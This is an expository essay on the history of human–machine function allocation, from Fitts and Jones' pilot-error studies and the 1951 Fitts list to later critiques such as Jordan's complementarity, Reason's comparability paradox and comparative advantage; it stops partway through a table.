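# Function allocation between humans and machines: the history of the question and why it persists

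## What is function allocation?

Function allocation is the decision about which parts of a system's work people do and which parts machines do. Somebody makes that decision, on purpose or by default, whenever an organisation builds a cockpit, a power station control room or a warehouse. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and how to design equipment to suit them. The field's founders in the 1940s called it human engineering or engineering psychology. The modern argument over how to divide the work starts with *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which included eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. Researchers have criticised that list ever since, and designers have continued to use it.

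A *function* is something a system must get done to reach its goal, such as keeping two aircraft apart, described without saying who or what does it. Once a designer gives a function to a particular person or machine, it becomes a *task*, such as the controller's task of watching a radar screen for aircraft on converging paths. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, which can hide the allocation decision, because a designer who starts from a list of the controller's tasks has already decided what the controller will do. *Automation* is a machine's performance of a function that a person did or could do. The *operator* is the person who runs or supervises the system while it works.

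### Two aircraft and one runway

Suppose two aircraft are descending towards an airport and will reach the same runway at the same time. Someone or something must detect the conflict, predict how close the aircraft will come to each other, choose a remedy (slow one aircraft, turn it, or send it round for another approach), instruct the pilots, and check that they comply. We can describe all five functions without saying whether a person or a computer performs them, and a designer could divide them between the two in several ways.

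| Function | Controller with radar | Computer warns | Computer advises | Computer controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the conflict | Controller | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Predict the paths | Controller | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Choose a remedy | Controller | Controller | Computer proposes, controller decides | Computer |
| Instruct the pilots | Controller | Controller | Controller | Computer |
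| Check that they comply | Controller | Controller | Computer | Controller |

Any of the four arrangements could keep the aircraft apart on an ordinary day. They differ in cost, how much traffic they can handle, and what happens when something breaks. If the computer fails in the "computer warns" arrangement, the controller loses an alarm but still chooses remedies every day. If it fails in the "computer controls" arrangement, the controller has to take over four functions at once. Functions could also move from one group of people to another. For example, the pilots might see each other's positions on cockpit displays and agree between themselves who lands first.

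Even in the left-hand column, a machine does part of the work. A radar set finds the aircraft, and the controller notices that they are converging. If the designer had split "detect the conflict" into those two parts, the first column would also have included a machine. The designer therefore has to choose how finely to divide the work before allocating it, and that choice shapes the allocation. In one cell of the table, the person and computer share a function, an arrangement that later researchers graded into levels of automation.

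### Who can, who should, and who answers for it

Arguments about cases like this one often confuse three questions: who can perform a function, who should perform it, and who is accountable for the result.

Engineers can test whether a computer can predict two flight paths, and the answer may change when somebody builds a better computer. Whether the computer should make the predictions also depends on what it costs, how it fails, whether the remaining tasks form a job that a person can do well, and how much practice controllers need to be able to work without it. An airport might reasonably keep a function with its controllers even though a machine does it slightly better, or give a machine a function that it does slightly worse because the controllers have more pressing work.

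*Authority* is the power to decide or act, and *responsibility* is being answerable for what happens. A person can have one without the other. In the "computer controls" arrangement, an inquiry might still hold the human controller responsible for a collision, although the computer chose the remedy and sent the instruction. The controller had real authority only if there was enough time and information to overrule the computer.

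Mixing up the questions leads to two bad inferences: that the computer should decide because it predicts better, and that the controller must be the one deciding because the controller is responsible. The second has some appeal because it seems unfair to blame people for choices they did not make, but moving the responsibility to whoever built or bought the computer would also remove the unfairness. Neither argument settles the allocation without a further premise about what the system should achieve and at whose risk.

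### From choosing pilots to changing cockpits

In the 1940s the United States Army Air Forces mixed up the same questions in the label "pilot error". Engineers customarily dealt with accidents caused by mechanical failure or poor maintenance, while accidents caused by pilot error went to the people in charge of selection, training and operations (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1947). The label assigned responsibility for the crash, and in practice it also limited the response to choosing better pilots or training them harder.

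Psychologists had mostly gone along with this. In *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, Fitts (1947) wrote that industrial psychologists selected and trained workers for existing machinery and rarely tried to improve it. Paul Fitts then headed a psychology branch at Wright Field, the Air Forces' engineering centre in Ohio. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) wrote that psychologists had usually accepted the engineer's work as a fait accompli.

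The Second World War made the consequences of that attitude more serious. The services were racing to produce new weapons and train very large numbers of men to use them, and in many cases man and machine worked poorly together. Early in the war, the Applied Psychology Unit at Cambridge University began studying the design of equipment for aircraft and armoured vehicles. Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory worked on communication equipment. A psychology panel of the US National Defense Research Committee, which sponsored civilian research for the war, began with selection and training and later focused largely on the design of fire-control equipment, which is used to aim guns. The branch at Wright Field opened on 1 July 1945.

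By then Fitts claimed that minor changes in design frequently improved an operator's performance more than months of intensive training or careful screening for aptitude. He was promoting a young field that he helped to lead, and he presented the claim as a general finding without giving a ratio. One of his examples shows why it was plausible. A B-29 bomber was crossing the Atlantic when its number-one engine began to lose fuel pressure. The flight engineer, hurrying to fix it, pulled the control for number four and shut down a healthy engine. On a B-29 the engineer sat facing the tail, so the number-one engine was on his right, but the designers had put its control on his left. Better selection or training might have prevented the mistake, but reversing the order of the controls would have removed the source of confusion for every engineer.

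### The 460 "pilot-error" experiences

Fitts and a colleague, Captain Richard Jones, set out to find how many such traps there were. From December 1945 their unit collected accounts from Air Force pilots, who volunteered them in individual discussions, group interviews and written reports. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the researchers asked each pilot to describe in detail an error in operating a cockpit control, either his own or one he had watched someone else make. They accepted only factual reports of flying experiences, to keep out opinions and theories. They sorted 460 errors into six types.

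| Type of error | What happened | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The pilot confused one control with another, or could not identify the one he needed | 229 | 50% |
| Adjustment | He moved a control too fast, too slowly, to the wrong position or in the wrong sequence | 83 | 18% |
| Forgetting | He failed to check, unlock or use a control at the proper time | 83 | 18% |
| Reversal | He moved a control the opposite way from the one required | 27 | 6% |
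| Unintentional activation | He operated a control without noticing | 24 | 5% |
| Unable to reach | He could not reach a control, or had to put his head down in the cockpit to grasp it | 14 | 3% |

In the largest group, 89 errors, pilots confused the engine's throttle, propeller and fuel mixture levers. From left to right, the B-25 bomber had throttles, propeller controls and mixture controls. The C-47 transport had the propeller controls on the left and the throttles in the centre, while the C-82 transport had the throttles in the centre and the propeller controls on the right. One pilot, too low on his landing approach in a C-47, reached for more power but gripped the propeller control, because his hand went to where the throttles are in a B-25. He was high enough to correct the mistake.

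The pilot had learned to find the throttle without looking, as a good pilot should, but that skill misled him in this aircraft. Fitts and Jones thought that pilots with thousands of hours might be *more* prone to such errors in a new aircraft if they had done most of their flying in one or two older models. If so, the usual remedy for pilot error could make things worse. They conservatively estimated that differences between cockpits caused more than half of all control errors.

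Another 72 errors came from confusing the flap control with the landing-gear control. In one case, a loaded B-25C had just cleared the end of a short runway when its pilot signalled for wheels up. The copilot instead raised the flaps, which were helping to hold the aircraft in the air, and it brushed along the treetops at 125 miles an hour. Pilots often blamed this mistake on how close the two controls were, and a new design rule required the flap handle to be above the landing-gear handle and at least twelve inches from it.

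A companion study, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947), gave the argument some support. Fitts and Jones analysed 270 errors in reading instruments and found them among pilots at every level of experience. In 13 per cent of the errors, the pilot misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet. They concluded that proper design should eliminate most of the errors, but only after much more research.

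These numbers are based on what pilots remembered and chose to report, so a share of 50 per cent is a share of the reports and does not measure how often a pilot who reaches for a throttle gets the wrong lever. Fitts and Jones also assumed from the start that many accidents result from the design and placing of equipment, and they did not set up a test that could have refuted this. The case for blaming design is strongest where the mistake matches a known difference between two aircraft, as it does in the C-47, and weaker elsewhere. For example, Fitts and Jones suggested that a pilot pressing hard on the left rudder after losing his right engine might instinctively shut down the left one, but admitted that they had no direct evidence for this. Fitts later classed the method among techniques for finding problems that experiments should then investigate, which seems the right way to read it.

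*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989), a follow-up that applied the same questions to drivers and computer users, found that the classification's categories for control errors carried over better than those for instrument-reading errors.

### When redesign becomes reallocation

Some of the remedies that Fitts and Jones proposed shifted tasks from the pilot to a machine, rather than just rearranging the cockpit. Sixteen of the forgetting errors were take-offs with the flight controls still locked. In one of them, the crew of a B-24 discovered the locks at 50 or 60 miles an hour on a short runway at night. Fitts and Jones recommended an interlock that would prevent the pilot from advancing the throttles until he had completed every essential check. They also wanted a warning light inside each engine's shutdown button that would come on when the throttle was forward but the engine's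 turning force had dropped. The interlock would catch a missed check, and the light would identify the dead engine. Both are allocations of function, although Fitts and Jones presented them as improvements to controls.

They also came close to stating a policy that the person should make the decisions and the machine should do as much of the mechanical work as possible. They complained that designers had tended to "let the pilot do it" whenever an automatic mechanism was technically difficult. In their ideal design, the pilot would decide what he wanted and when, and then make the simplest movement that could bring it about.

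A piece of statistics pushed in the same direction. Fitts, drawing on work by the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, considered a system whose parts contribute separate, uncorrelated errors of typical size *a*, *b*, *c* and so on. The error *T* of the whole system is then given by

*T*² = *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + …

Because the terms are squared, the largest one dominates. If the machines in a system contribute an error of 10 and the people an error of 50, the total is √(100 + 2,500), or about 51. Eliminating the machtines' error would reduce the total only to 50, an improvement of 2 per cent, while eliminating the human error would reduce it to 10. The formula suits errors of measurement, such as a navigator's estimate of position, better than mistakes such as using the wrong lever, and it needs modification if one part's errors depend on another's. Designers could still use it to identify the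 largest source of error, but not to decide whether to give the operator a better instrument or take the operator out of that part of the work.

That choice arose naturally in air traffic control, where guiding aircraft around an airport involved pilots, ground controllers and often several radar operators, with a human reaction time at every step. Fitts and colleagues reported on the subject in 1951. In the foreword, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee responsible for the report, endorsed the principle that "machines should be made for men". He also drew attention to a more radical view, that people might be such poor monitors of machines that the essential responsibility for monitoring should go to machines as well. If that view is right, the controller in the last column of the runway table, who watches a computer at work, has a job that people do badly, and a clearer screen may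 not be enough to fix the problem. Viteles expected readers to dispute the point and thought that research could settle it.

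## What did the 1951 Fitts report say?

The claim that people make poor monitors, which Viteles expected readers to dispute, appeared in a research plan that Fitts and colleagues wrote for the Air Navigation Development Board. The board was a US government body developing navigation and traffic control equipment with the civil aviation authority, the Air Force and the Navy. While engineers planned a new control system, the board needed to know what psychologists should study. It paid for the project through the National Research Council, whose Committee on Aviation Psychology oversaw the work. Ohio State University ran the project.

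Fitts edited the report and wrote it with nine other psychologists: Chapanis, Garner and Gebhard of Johns Hopkins, Frick and Grether of two Air Force laboratories, Henneman of Virginia, Kappauf of Princeton, Newman of Harvard and Williams of Illinois. They met at intervals during the summer of 1950, visited manufacturers and control centres, and had an assistant interview 60 air traffic controllers. Late in August they spent ten days together planning and writing a first draft, which they revised three times with advice from more than 25 other specialists. They declined to say who had written which chapter, so the "Fitts list" is the work of a group, though it is named only after Fitts.

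Most of the report's 84 pages deal with displays, airport lighting, voice communication and research methods. The division of work between people and machines takes up part of one seven-page chapter.

### Four roles for the operator

The chapter begins with a forecast. What might people do in the traffic control system of the future? Fitts and colleagues described four possibilities:

1. **Fully automatic control.** The system has no operators, and people only build and maintain the machinery.
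2. **Automatic control with human monitoring.** People watch the machinery, maintain it and take over in an emergency.
3. **Semi-automatic control.** Machines do most of the work, and people routinely perform certain critical functions that call for reasoning, judgment, planning or decisions.
4. **Human control with mechanical aids.** People do most of the critical tasks, with better computers, displays and communications than controllers had in 1950.

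In the runway example, "computer controls" is a case of the second role, and "computer advises" is close to the third. "Controller with radar" and "computer warns" are both versions of the fourth. None of the columns shows full automation, because a person has something to do in each.

Fitts and his colleagues did not choose one of the four roles, and they warned that the four might not be equally feasible or desirable. They expected people to have heavy duties in air traffic control for a good many years, which made full automation a distant prospect. Most of their argument was about the second role, which they thought might often not work well.

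### Why a monitor might fail

An automatic system with a human monitor depends on the monitor's ability to take over when the machinery fails. To decide sensibly in an emergency, he has to understand the traffic at that moment and just before it. He therefore has to follow the traffic closely even when the machinery is working and he has very little to do. Fitts and colleagues thought that people in this position tend to become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm could alert him when the equipment failed, but his immediate reactions might still be far from adequate.

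The Fitts report cited N. H. Mackworth on the effects of inactivity but gave none of his measurements. Mackworth had published research in 1948 and 1950 on how vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a signal over a long period, breaks down during prolonged visual search. The report extended his findings to a harder job. A controller who watches a computer at work resembles a person who searches a display for hours, but the controller also has to understand a changing situation and then act on it.

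The Fitts report also acknowledged apparent counterexamples to the idea that people cannot efficiently monitor automatic equipment. People monitored electrical substations, for instance, and in certain special cases a person might be a more dependable monitor than a machine. The report described its conclusions about alertness as well supported by present knowledge, but a few pages later in the same chapter it listed the idea about monitoring as a hypothesis that needed testing, perhaps in power plants or at military lookout posts. The second description seems fairer to the evidence available then. Experimenters took up the question in later decades.

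Fitts and his colleagues drew two recommendations for job design from this argument. Operators should have an active role, because activity keeps them alert, helps them follow the situation and maintains their proficiency. The work should also be interesting in itself. Fitts and his colleagues had no simple rules for making a job interesting, but they thought psychologists already knew a good deal that designers could use.

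### Overload, and the telephone exchange

People might still have an advantage in another kind of emergency, when a system receives more work than it can handle. Automatic dial telephone exchanges had broken down completely when disasters overloaded them. According to informed opinion at the time, switchboard operators would have connected at least some of the calls.

This compares what happened with what people believed would have happened, and Fitts and colleagues gave it little weight. They called their information on overload very sketchy and doubted that the example would generalise. They also pointed out that under extreme stress some people break down completely while others perform creditably.

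A later chapter of the report described an experiment that could settle such questions, called a test to breakdown. The experimenter gives a system harder and harder problems until it fails. One system may do slightly better than another in light traffic but collapse under a load at which the other can still handle some of the work, so a designer who compared them only in light traffic would choose the wrong one. The report also suggested examining the records of telephone exchanges during wartime, floods and partial power failures.

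### Machines should monitor people

The report was much less cautious about human error. It said that machines are fallible but can generally carry out specific functions with fewer errors than people make. It concluded that safety should not depend mainly on human alertness and decisions, and that "in general machines should monitor humans". Fitts and his colleagues knew that this reversed the common view. They wanted equipment that would make it impossible for anyone, in an aircraft or on the ground, to break a basic safety rule, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

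Fitts and Jones had recommended the same kind of device for the cockpit, an interlock on the throttles. The railways had set a larger precedent long ago by giving people the job of keeping trains moving and relying mainly on automatic machines to guard against collisions. Some air traffic control centres already had a modest aid of this sort, a panel of lights that showed which altitudes were free in the stack of aircraft waiting to land, with a duplicate in the control tower. Of the 35 route controllers surveyed, 17 asked for such equipment.

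The proposal works best for rules that an engineer can state exactly. A machine can check whether two aircraft have the same altitude at the same time and place, but it's much harder to build one that can check whether a controller's plan for the next half hour is wise. A device that makes an assignment impossible also removes the controller's authority to make it, even if an emergency gives him a good reason. The chapter does not discuss whether he should be able to override the device.

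The report also gave reasons to be careful about trusting machines. Military radars in the field often had only 50 to 75 per cent of their theoretical range. Psychologists at Johns Hopkins had run an experiment with two radar sets, two target simulators and several operators to find out where a radar system's errors came from. The largest source of error was whether someone had left the radar on standby the night before. The psychologists had assumed that day-to-day variation came from the operators, but the radars' own performance varied more between days than an operator's reports of identical targets did. People also have to calibrate and repair any automatic monitor, and their mistakes can have the same consequences as an operator's.

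### The eleven statements

The list came after these arguments, as part of a search for general answers about what people and machines each do better. Fitts and colleagues wrote that people appeared to be better than the machines of the day in six respects and worse in five.

| Who does it better | Ability | Reason or example in the report |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting small amounts of light or sound | The eye can detect a match flaring 15 miles away on a dark night |
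| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | We recognise our own car from any angle, in any light, dusty or clean |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | A machine tries only the kinds of solution that its designer planned |
| People | Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part when needed | We fit what we remember into what we already know, and can recall it years later |
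| People | Reasoning inductively | Einstein's theory began with an idea of this kind |
| People | Exercising judgment | An experienced controller can deal with an emergency unlike any he has seen |
| Machines | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | An automatic pilot reacts much faster than a human one |
| Machines | Performing repetitive, routine tasks | They make fewer errors, give more uniform results and do not get bored |
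| Machines | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely | People have trouble clearing their minds of old data |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including computation | A machine can examine every deduction from a set of postulates and reject the invalid ones |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | A person can usually attend to only one difficult problem at a time |

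Some items rested on measurements. In the experiment behind the claim about speed, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see either their instruments or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they used instruments and 1.35 seconds when they looked outside. The claims about sight and hearing drew on a large body of laboratory work. The claims about improvisation and judgment had no such measurements behind them. The report called judgment "nebulous" and said that psychologists did not yet fully understand flexibility. To illustrate flexibility, it invited readers to think of how many ways its authors could have written the paragraph.

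In the 1951 Fitts report, inductive reasoning means forming a new principle from many observations, while deductive reasoning means working out what follows from given principles. A machine could reason deductively faster and more accurately than any person, but somebody had to supply the principles. Much of the list reflects this division between setting rules and applying them. Improvisation, induction and judgment deal with cases for which nobody has yet written a rule, while routine work and computation apply existing rules.

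The eleven abilities are not independent. The report explains judgment largely as the result of storing a great deal and recalling the right part of it, which is the fourth item. The summary at the front of the report gives a slightly different list, with six items on each side. It counts speed and power separately and puts "memory" where the chapter has judgment, although long-term storage was already on the list. The report also qualifies some of the items. For example, human senses are superior only for the kinds of light and sound that people can perceive. Machines can respond to energy outside those bands, which is why radar can find an aircraft in cloud.

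### What the authors left open

Just before the list, in the report's best-known hedge, Fitts and colleagues wrote that any comparison of people and machines must carry the warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Throughout, they compared people with "present-day machines". This was prudent, since *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) found that people now consider machines superior in detection, perception and long-term memory.

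The Fitts report described its comparisons of humans and machines as a starting point and made better knowledge of their abilities the first objective of its proposed research. To divide the work well, a designer would need to know how well people perform a particular task, how much individuals differ, how much training they require, and how to measure a person and a machine on the same scale. The chapter doesn't state a rule that each function should go to whichever performs it better, but readers can easily supply one, because the report introduced the list as a help in dividing responsibility and gave no other method for using it.

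Such a rule would also leave out several matters that the report raised but set aside, including cost and job life. Fitts and his colleagues supposed that, for any fixed sum of money, one combination of people and machines is probably the most efficient, but they did not try to find it. Controllers told them that fifteen years was a long time to do the work and that there were few opportunities for promotion, so a system could wear out its people decades before they retired.

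Training had already caused trouble in control centres. Controllers tracked flights on boards of paper strips, and assistants had learned the job by watching them. A new type of board put the assistant opposite the controller, where he could not see what the controller was doing. Two chief controllers now said that none of their assistants was ready for promotion, though some had been in the post for more than two years. The report said that the government might soon have to open special schools. The new layout had taken away the assistants' way of learning, even though no machine had taken over any of the controller's functions.

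Fitts and his colleagues also recognised that operators lose skills they seldom use. A pilot who relies on the autopilot may become worse at flying by hand, and one who always uses automatic landing equipment may lose the ability to land without it. They said they had not considered this problem directly, but it is important to their argument about monitoring, because a person who takes over from a failed machine needs practised skills as well as an up-to-date picture of the traffic.

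### The runway, function by function

The 1951 Fitts report described the runway as the bottleneck of the whole air traffic system, the smallest space that every aircraft must occupy at some time. The five functions from the earlier example are therefore a reasonable test of the report's list.

| Function | Abilities that favour a person | Abilities that favour a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the conflict | Perceiving patterns | Routine work; doing many things at once |
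| Predict the paths | None | Computation |
| Choose a remedy | Judgment; improvisation; recall of similar cases | Deduction, if existing rules cover the case |
| Instruct the pilots | None | Speed and routine work, for standard instructions |
| Check that they comply | Perceiving patterns | Routine work; doing many things at once |

The answer is clearest for predicting the paths, because that task is computation. In 1951 this answer partly relied on future developments, since controllers had no commonly available method of computing the shortest safe path for each aircraft. The prediction would also be only as good as its inputs. During the Berlin Airlift of 1948, pilots left at intervals of three or four minutes but could not keep that spacing along the air corridors.

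For detection and checking, the list has entries favoring both humans and machines, but no weights for comparing them. The report's argument about alertness is a better guide. If people are bad at watching for rare events, a machine should look for the conflict and check that the pilots comply. Fitts and colleagues gave an operator's failure to notice two radar blips on a collision course as an example of human error.

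The choice of remedy depends on how unusual the situation is. If a standard procedure covers it, the machine should apply the procedure, and if not, a person should use judgment. The Fitts report said much the same, that people would be necessary to the extent that designers failed to reduce operations to pre-set procedures. But somebody must first decide whether the procedure fits the case, and the list does not help a designer assign that decision.

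The list of eleven statements is least useful for deciding whether a human or a machine should instruct the pilots. A machine could send standard messages quickly, but none of the statements concerns communication between people. In 1950, pilots sometimes questioned or rejected a clearance, then exchanged messages with the control centre until both accepted a new one.

The list also doesn't help decide whether a task given to a person should go to the controller or the pilot. For that, the report gave a separate principle, that the best-informed person should make the decision. A pilot knows his fuel and whether ice is forming on the wings, while a controller knows about the other traffic, which suggests that the controller should decide who lands first. The report added that nobody should have too much to do. A pilot making an instrument approach is very busy, and the report described how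 either a person or a machine could help him. A radar operator on the ground could tell him which heading and rate of descent to fly, or a computer in the cockpit could tell him how far to bank and pitch.

Suppose a designer accepts the available answers and has a machine detect the conflict, predict the paths and check the result, while the controller chooses the remedy. Each allocation looks sensible, but a controller who no longer looks for conflicts or works out paths may not understand the traffic well enough to choose well. The report had raised this worry about human monitors, but a designer who goes through the list one function at a time would miss it.

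The controllers in the survey divided the work in a broadly similar way. When the interviewer asked the 35 route controllers which operations machines could do as well or better, 18 named posting flight information and 16 named calculating and estimating. They thought machines could not take over planning and decisions. Only one mentioned warning of collisions, the function the authors most wanted to protect with machinery. The question was open-ended, so the other 34 may not have thought of it.

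### The nickname

In the 1951 chapter, the ten psychologists offered some general answers about what humans and machines each do better, a few of which they described as little better than informed opinion. Fitts later came to doubt that making a list had been a good idea. The list's nickname, MABA-MABA, dates from 1970 and became common in the 1980s. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) expands it as "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". It also describes the list as a rigorous method that Fitts proposed for comparing the two, which is more than the 1951 chapter claimed.

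## Can people and machines be compared task by task?

Ten years after the 1951 Fitts report, the human factors specialists Swain and Wohl reviewed how designers might divide the work of testing equipment between people and machines. They found no adequate systematic method and called this gap probably the central problem in human factors engineering. In their view, the research and experience since the Fitts report had brought the field no closer to its goal than the report itself had. Nehemiah Jordan quoted their verdict in 1963 and asked why so much hard work had failed.

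Jordan thought the researchers were making the wrong kind of comparison. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, quote him as accepting that the facts in every existing version of the list were correct. He objected that a designer who compares a person with a machine must describe both in the same terms, and that the terms that suit a comparison are those used for machines. Once someone has described a person's work that way, an engineer can build a machine to do it, so Jordan argued that we no longer need the person to the extent that the person is comparable to a machine.

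Suppose a designer records that a controller takes 20 seconds to predict two flight paths, with an average error of half a mile. The same two numbers could describe a computer, and sooner or later an engineer will build one that improves on both. But the numbers don't measure what the controller learned about the traffic while predicting the paths.

Jordan's alternative was *complementarity*, the view that designers should make people and machines support each other instead of ranking them against each other. He still compared them, writing that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. De Winter and Dodou regard this as a reduced form of the Fitts list, which seems fair. A designer who wants a computer to make up for a controller's weaknesses has to know what those weaknesses are. Jordan disagreed with the list over how to use the comparison, since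 two partners with different strengths might do best by working on the same function together.

Complaints about methods continued after the 1960s. A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which offered a general method itself, called the allocation of control functions an intractable problem that becomes more severe as systems become more complex. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, still saw little progress more than 60 years after researchers had recognised the problem.

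### Fitts and Chapanis reconsider

In 1962, before Jordan published his doubts, Fitts wrote that he had fallen into a "trap" by trying to make a list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He also anticipated the core of Jordan's argument. Fitts reasoned that if psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they have a mathematical model of it, and engineers should be able to use that model to build a device that performs the function at least as well. If engineers can't build the device, he argued, that only shows how little psychologists know.

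On this view, the human half of the 1951 list contained the abilities that psychologists did not yet understand, and people kept judgment and improvisation because nobody could explain them. Fitts probably overstated the point, because engineers may understand a function but lack a computer fast enough or a motor light enough to perform it. They can also automate a function without understanding how people perform it. Radar, for example, finds aircraft by a method that no human uses.

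Alphonse Chapanis, another of the ten psychologists who wrote the 1951 report, had joined the critics by 1965. One objection was that machines had overtaken people in many more categories than the report listed. The ten had warned that this might happen, but it still meant that designers could not safely use the list as written.

A designer could deal with that objection by updating the list every few years, but the other objection would apply even to a current list. According to De Winter and Dodou, critics including Chapanis pointed out between them that the list leaves out job satisfaction, fatigue, learning, differences between individuals, safety, cost, maintenance, social values and the organisation in which people work. Two countries with identical machines might reasonably allocate the same function differently if one is short of workers and the other is short of jobs.

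Later critics added that the list doesn't help when a person and a machine do a job equally well, or when neither can do it. Ties matter because designers often need only adequate performance. If both the controller and the computer notice every conflict with ten minutes to spare, it hardly matters which notices first, and the designer can choose between them on other grounds. If neither can notice conflicts in time, the designer has to change the system, perhaps by spacing the aircraft farther apart.

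### The comparability paradox

The psychologist James Reason wrote in 1987 that the credibility of the list "foundered on a simple paradox". Jordan, Fitts and Reason each put the argument a little differently, but we can reconstruct it as follows:

1. To compare a person with a machine at some function, a designer must be able to describe the function exactly.
2. If someone can describe a function exactly, engineers can build a machine that performs it at least as well as a person.
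3. Therefore, whenever a designer can make the comparison, the person cannot win it.
4. If nobody can describe a function exactly, no machine can perform it, and a person has to.
5. Therefore, the comparison never gives a designer a reason to choose the person.

If this is right, the list is useless as a method, because the designer would only need to ask whether anyone can describe the function, not whether a person or a machine does it better.

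The argument is valid, but its second premise is too strong. Chess has exact rules and an exact procedure for perfect play, which is to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could finish that procedure. Computers beat people by other methods, and for a long time they could not beat the best players. An exact description of a task does not guarantee a machine that can do it within the available time, weight and budget. The premise is more plausible as a long-run prediction, but a designer has to allocate functions to machines that exist or soon will.

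A deeper problem is that "describe exactly" can mean either defining success or listing the steps that lead to it. A comparison requires only a definition of success. A researcher can show a person and a computer the same thousand photographs and count how many faces each identifies correctly, without knowing how either recognises a face. But when Jordan wrote, programmers generally had to write down the steps to mechanise a function. The first premise is true only if "describe" means defining success, and the second was plausible in 1963 only if it means listing the steps. No single meaning makes both premises true, so the paradox did not show that comparison was pointless.

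Systems that learn from data also undermine the fourth premise. Engineers give such a system many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the correct ones. Nobody writes down the steps, so engineers could build systems that recognise faces before psychologists had explained how people do it. De Winter and Dodou observed that machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, which the 1951 report had said no machine could do. By 2011 they could list face recognition and lip-reading among the activities in which computers surpassed people under certain circumstances, and they noted that statistical prediction by computer was competing with human judgment.

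Learning systems help revive Jordan's worry in another form, though. If a designer can score a person's performance to compare it with a machine's, an engineer can often use the same scores to train a better machine. Measuring people carefully may therefore speed up their replacement, even when nobody understands how they do the work.

Even when a function can be scored, a machine can learn it only if there are enough examples and future cases resemble them. Real emergencies involving two aircraft and one runway are rare, so a program learning to choose remedies would have to practise mostly on simulated ones, and someone would have to judge whether the simulations were realistic. The same shortage of cases makes it hard to say how good the human controller is. For an emergency unlike any before it, any claim that a person or a computer has better judgment is largely a guess.

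De Winter and Dodou instead call the paradox fallacious, because the 1951 list explicitly credited people with abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. This is a good answer to critics who say that the list treats people as inferior machines, but a weak one to Reason, whose point was that the human half of the list consists of whatever nobody can describe. De Winter and Dodou's own examples of machine learning also suggest that those abilities may not remain exclusively human.

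### When the better performer should do something else

An accurate, up-to-date comparison of people and machines, if one is possible, still doesn't settle which should do what, even for a designer who cares only about output.

In such cases, economists apply the principle of *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo developed in the early nineteenth century. Under this principle, work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, gives the example of two people, one of whom is better at both management and secretarial work. It may still be more efficient to give all the secretarial work to the weaker performer if the stronger one's lead is larger in management.

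Charles Babbage applied the idea to factories. A man who could earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not spend part of the day turning a wheel, even though he might well be the best in the building at it. An employer could get the wheel turned for sixpence a day, a sixteenth or a twentieth of the price.

In 1960 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon extended the reasoning to people and machines, in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. He thought people had already lost most of their comparative advantage as a source of power, and had been losing it in simple, repetitive work of the eye, brain and hand. In his view, they kept their greatest advantage in flexible problem-solving, in the flexible use of their senses and hands, and in walking over rough ground, an ability that the eleven statements of 1951 do not mention.

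To illustrate the principle, suppose that in one hour a machine can make either 60 checks for conflicts or 12 plans for resolving them, while a person can make either 10 checks or 6 plans. The machine is six times as fast at checking but only twice as fast at planning. The control centre needs 6 plans an hour and as many checks as it can get.

| Who makes the plans | Person's hour | Machine's hour | Total output |
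|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 plans | 60 checks | 6 plans, 60 checks |
| Machine | 10 checks | 6 plans in half an hour, then 30 checks | 6 plans, 40 checks |

Having the machine make the plans, because it is the better planner, results in 20 fewer checks an hour than having the person make them. The machine could make five checks in the time it takes to make one plan, while the person could make fewer than two. A designer who followed the list literally and gave each function to whichever performs it better would assign both to the machine, with an even worse result. In an hour, the machine would make 6 plans and 30 checks while the person did nothing.

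This arrangement depends on machine time being scarce. Suppose the centre needs only 60 checks an hour and can run a second copy of the machine at almost no cost. The two machines together can make the 6 plans and up to 90 checks, so the person's work adds nothing to the output. The person's 6 plans save half an hour of machine time, so employing the person to plan makes economic sense only if an hour of the person's time costs less than half an hour of the machine's. As machines become cheaper, the most an employer would pay for that hour falls, and it can fall below a living wage even if the person plans as well as ever and keeps a comparative advantage in planning.

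Deadlines can also reverse the result. The person takes ten minutes to make a plan and the machine takes five. If a conflict leaves only eight minutes to act, the person's plan will arrive too late, even if the arrangement is efficient on average.

The example also assumes that all plans are equally good and that planning and checking do not affect each other. But a controller who stops checking may plan less well, so the figure of 6 plans an hour might be wrong for the job the designer has created. The same problem arises in going through the 1951 list one function at a time.

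Langlois notes that machines often change the tasks themselves, which further complicates the comparison. In his example, a carpenter still assembles a house with tools, but a machine has taken over the process of making plywood. Engineers who automate a sequence of human tasks typically have to redesign the work to suit the machine, sometimes radically, and the new process may not contain the old steps. If one machine now does what three workers used to do in turn, there may be no middle task on which a designer can compare it with the second worker. The designer can still compare the two processes as wholes.

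### The list as a theory of what designers automate

De Winter and Dodou set out to explain why the Fitts list had survived these objections, and they ended up defending it. They treat it as a scientific theory meant to explain or predict the allocations that designers have already made, not to guide engineering decisions. They judge it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use to assess models.

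| Criterion | De Winter and Dodou's case for the list |
|---|---|
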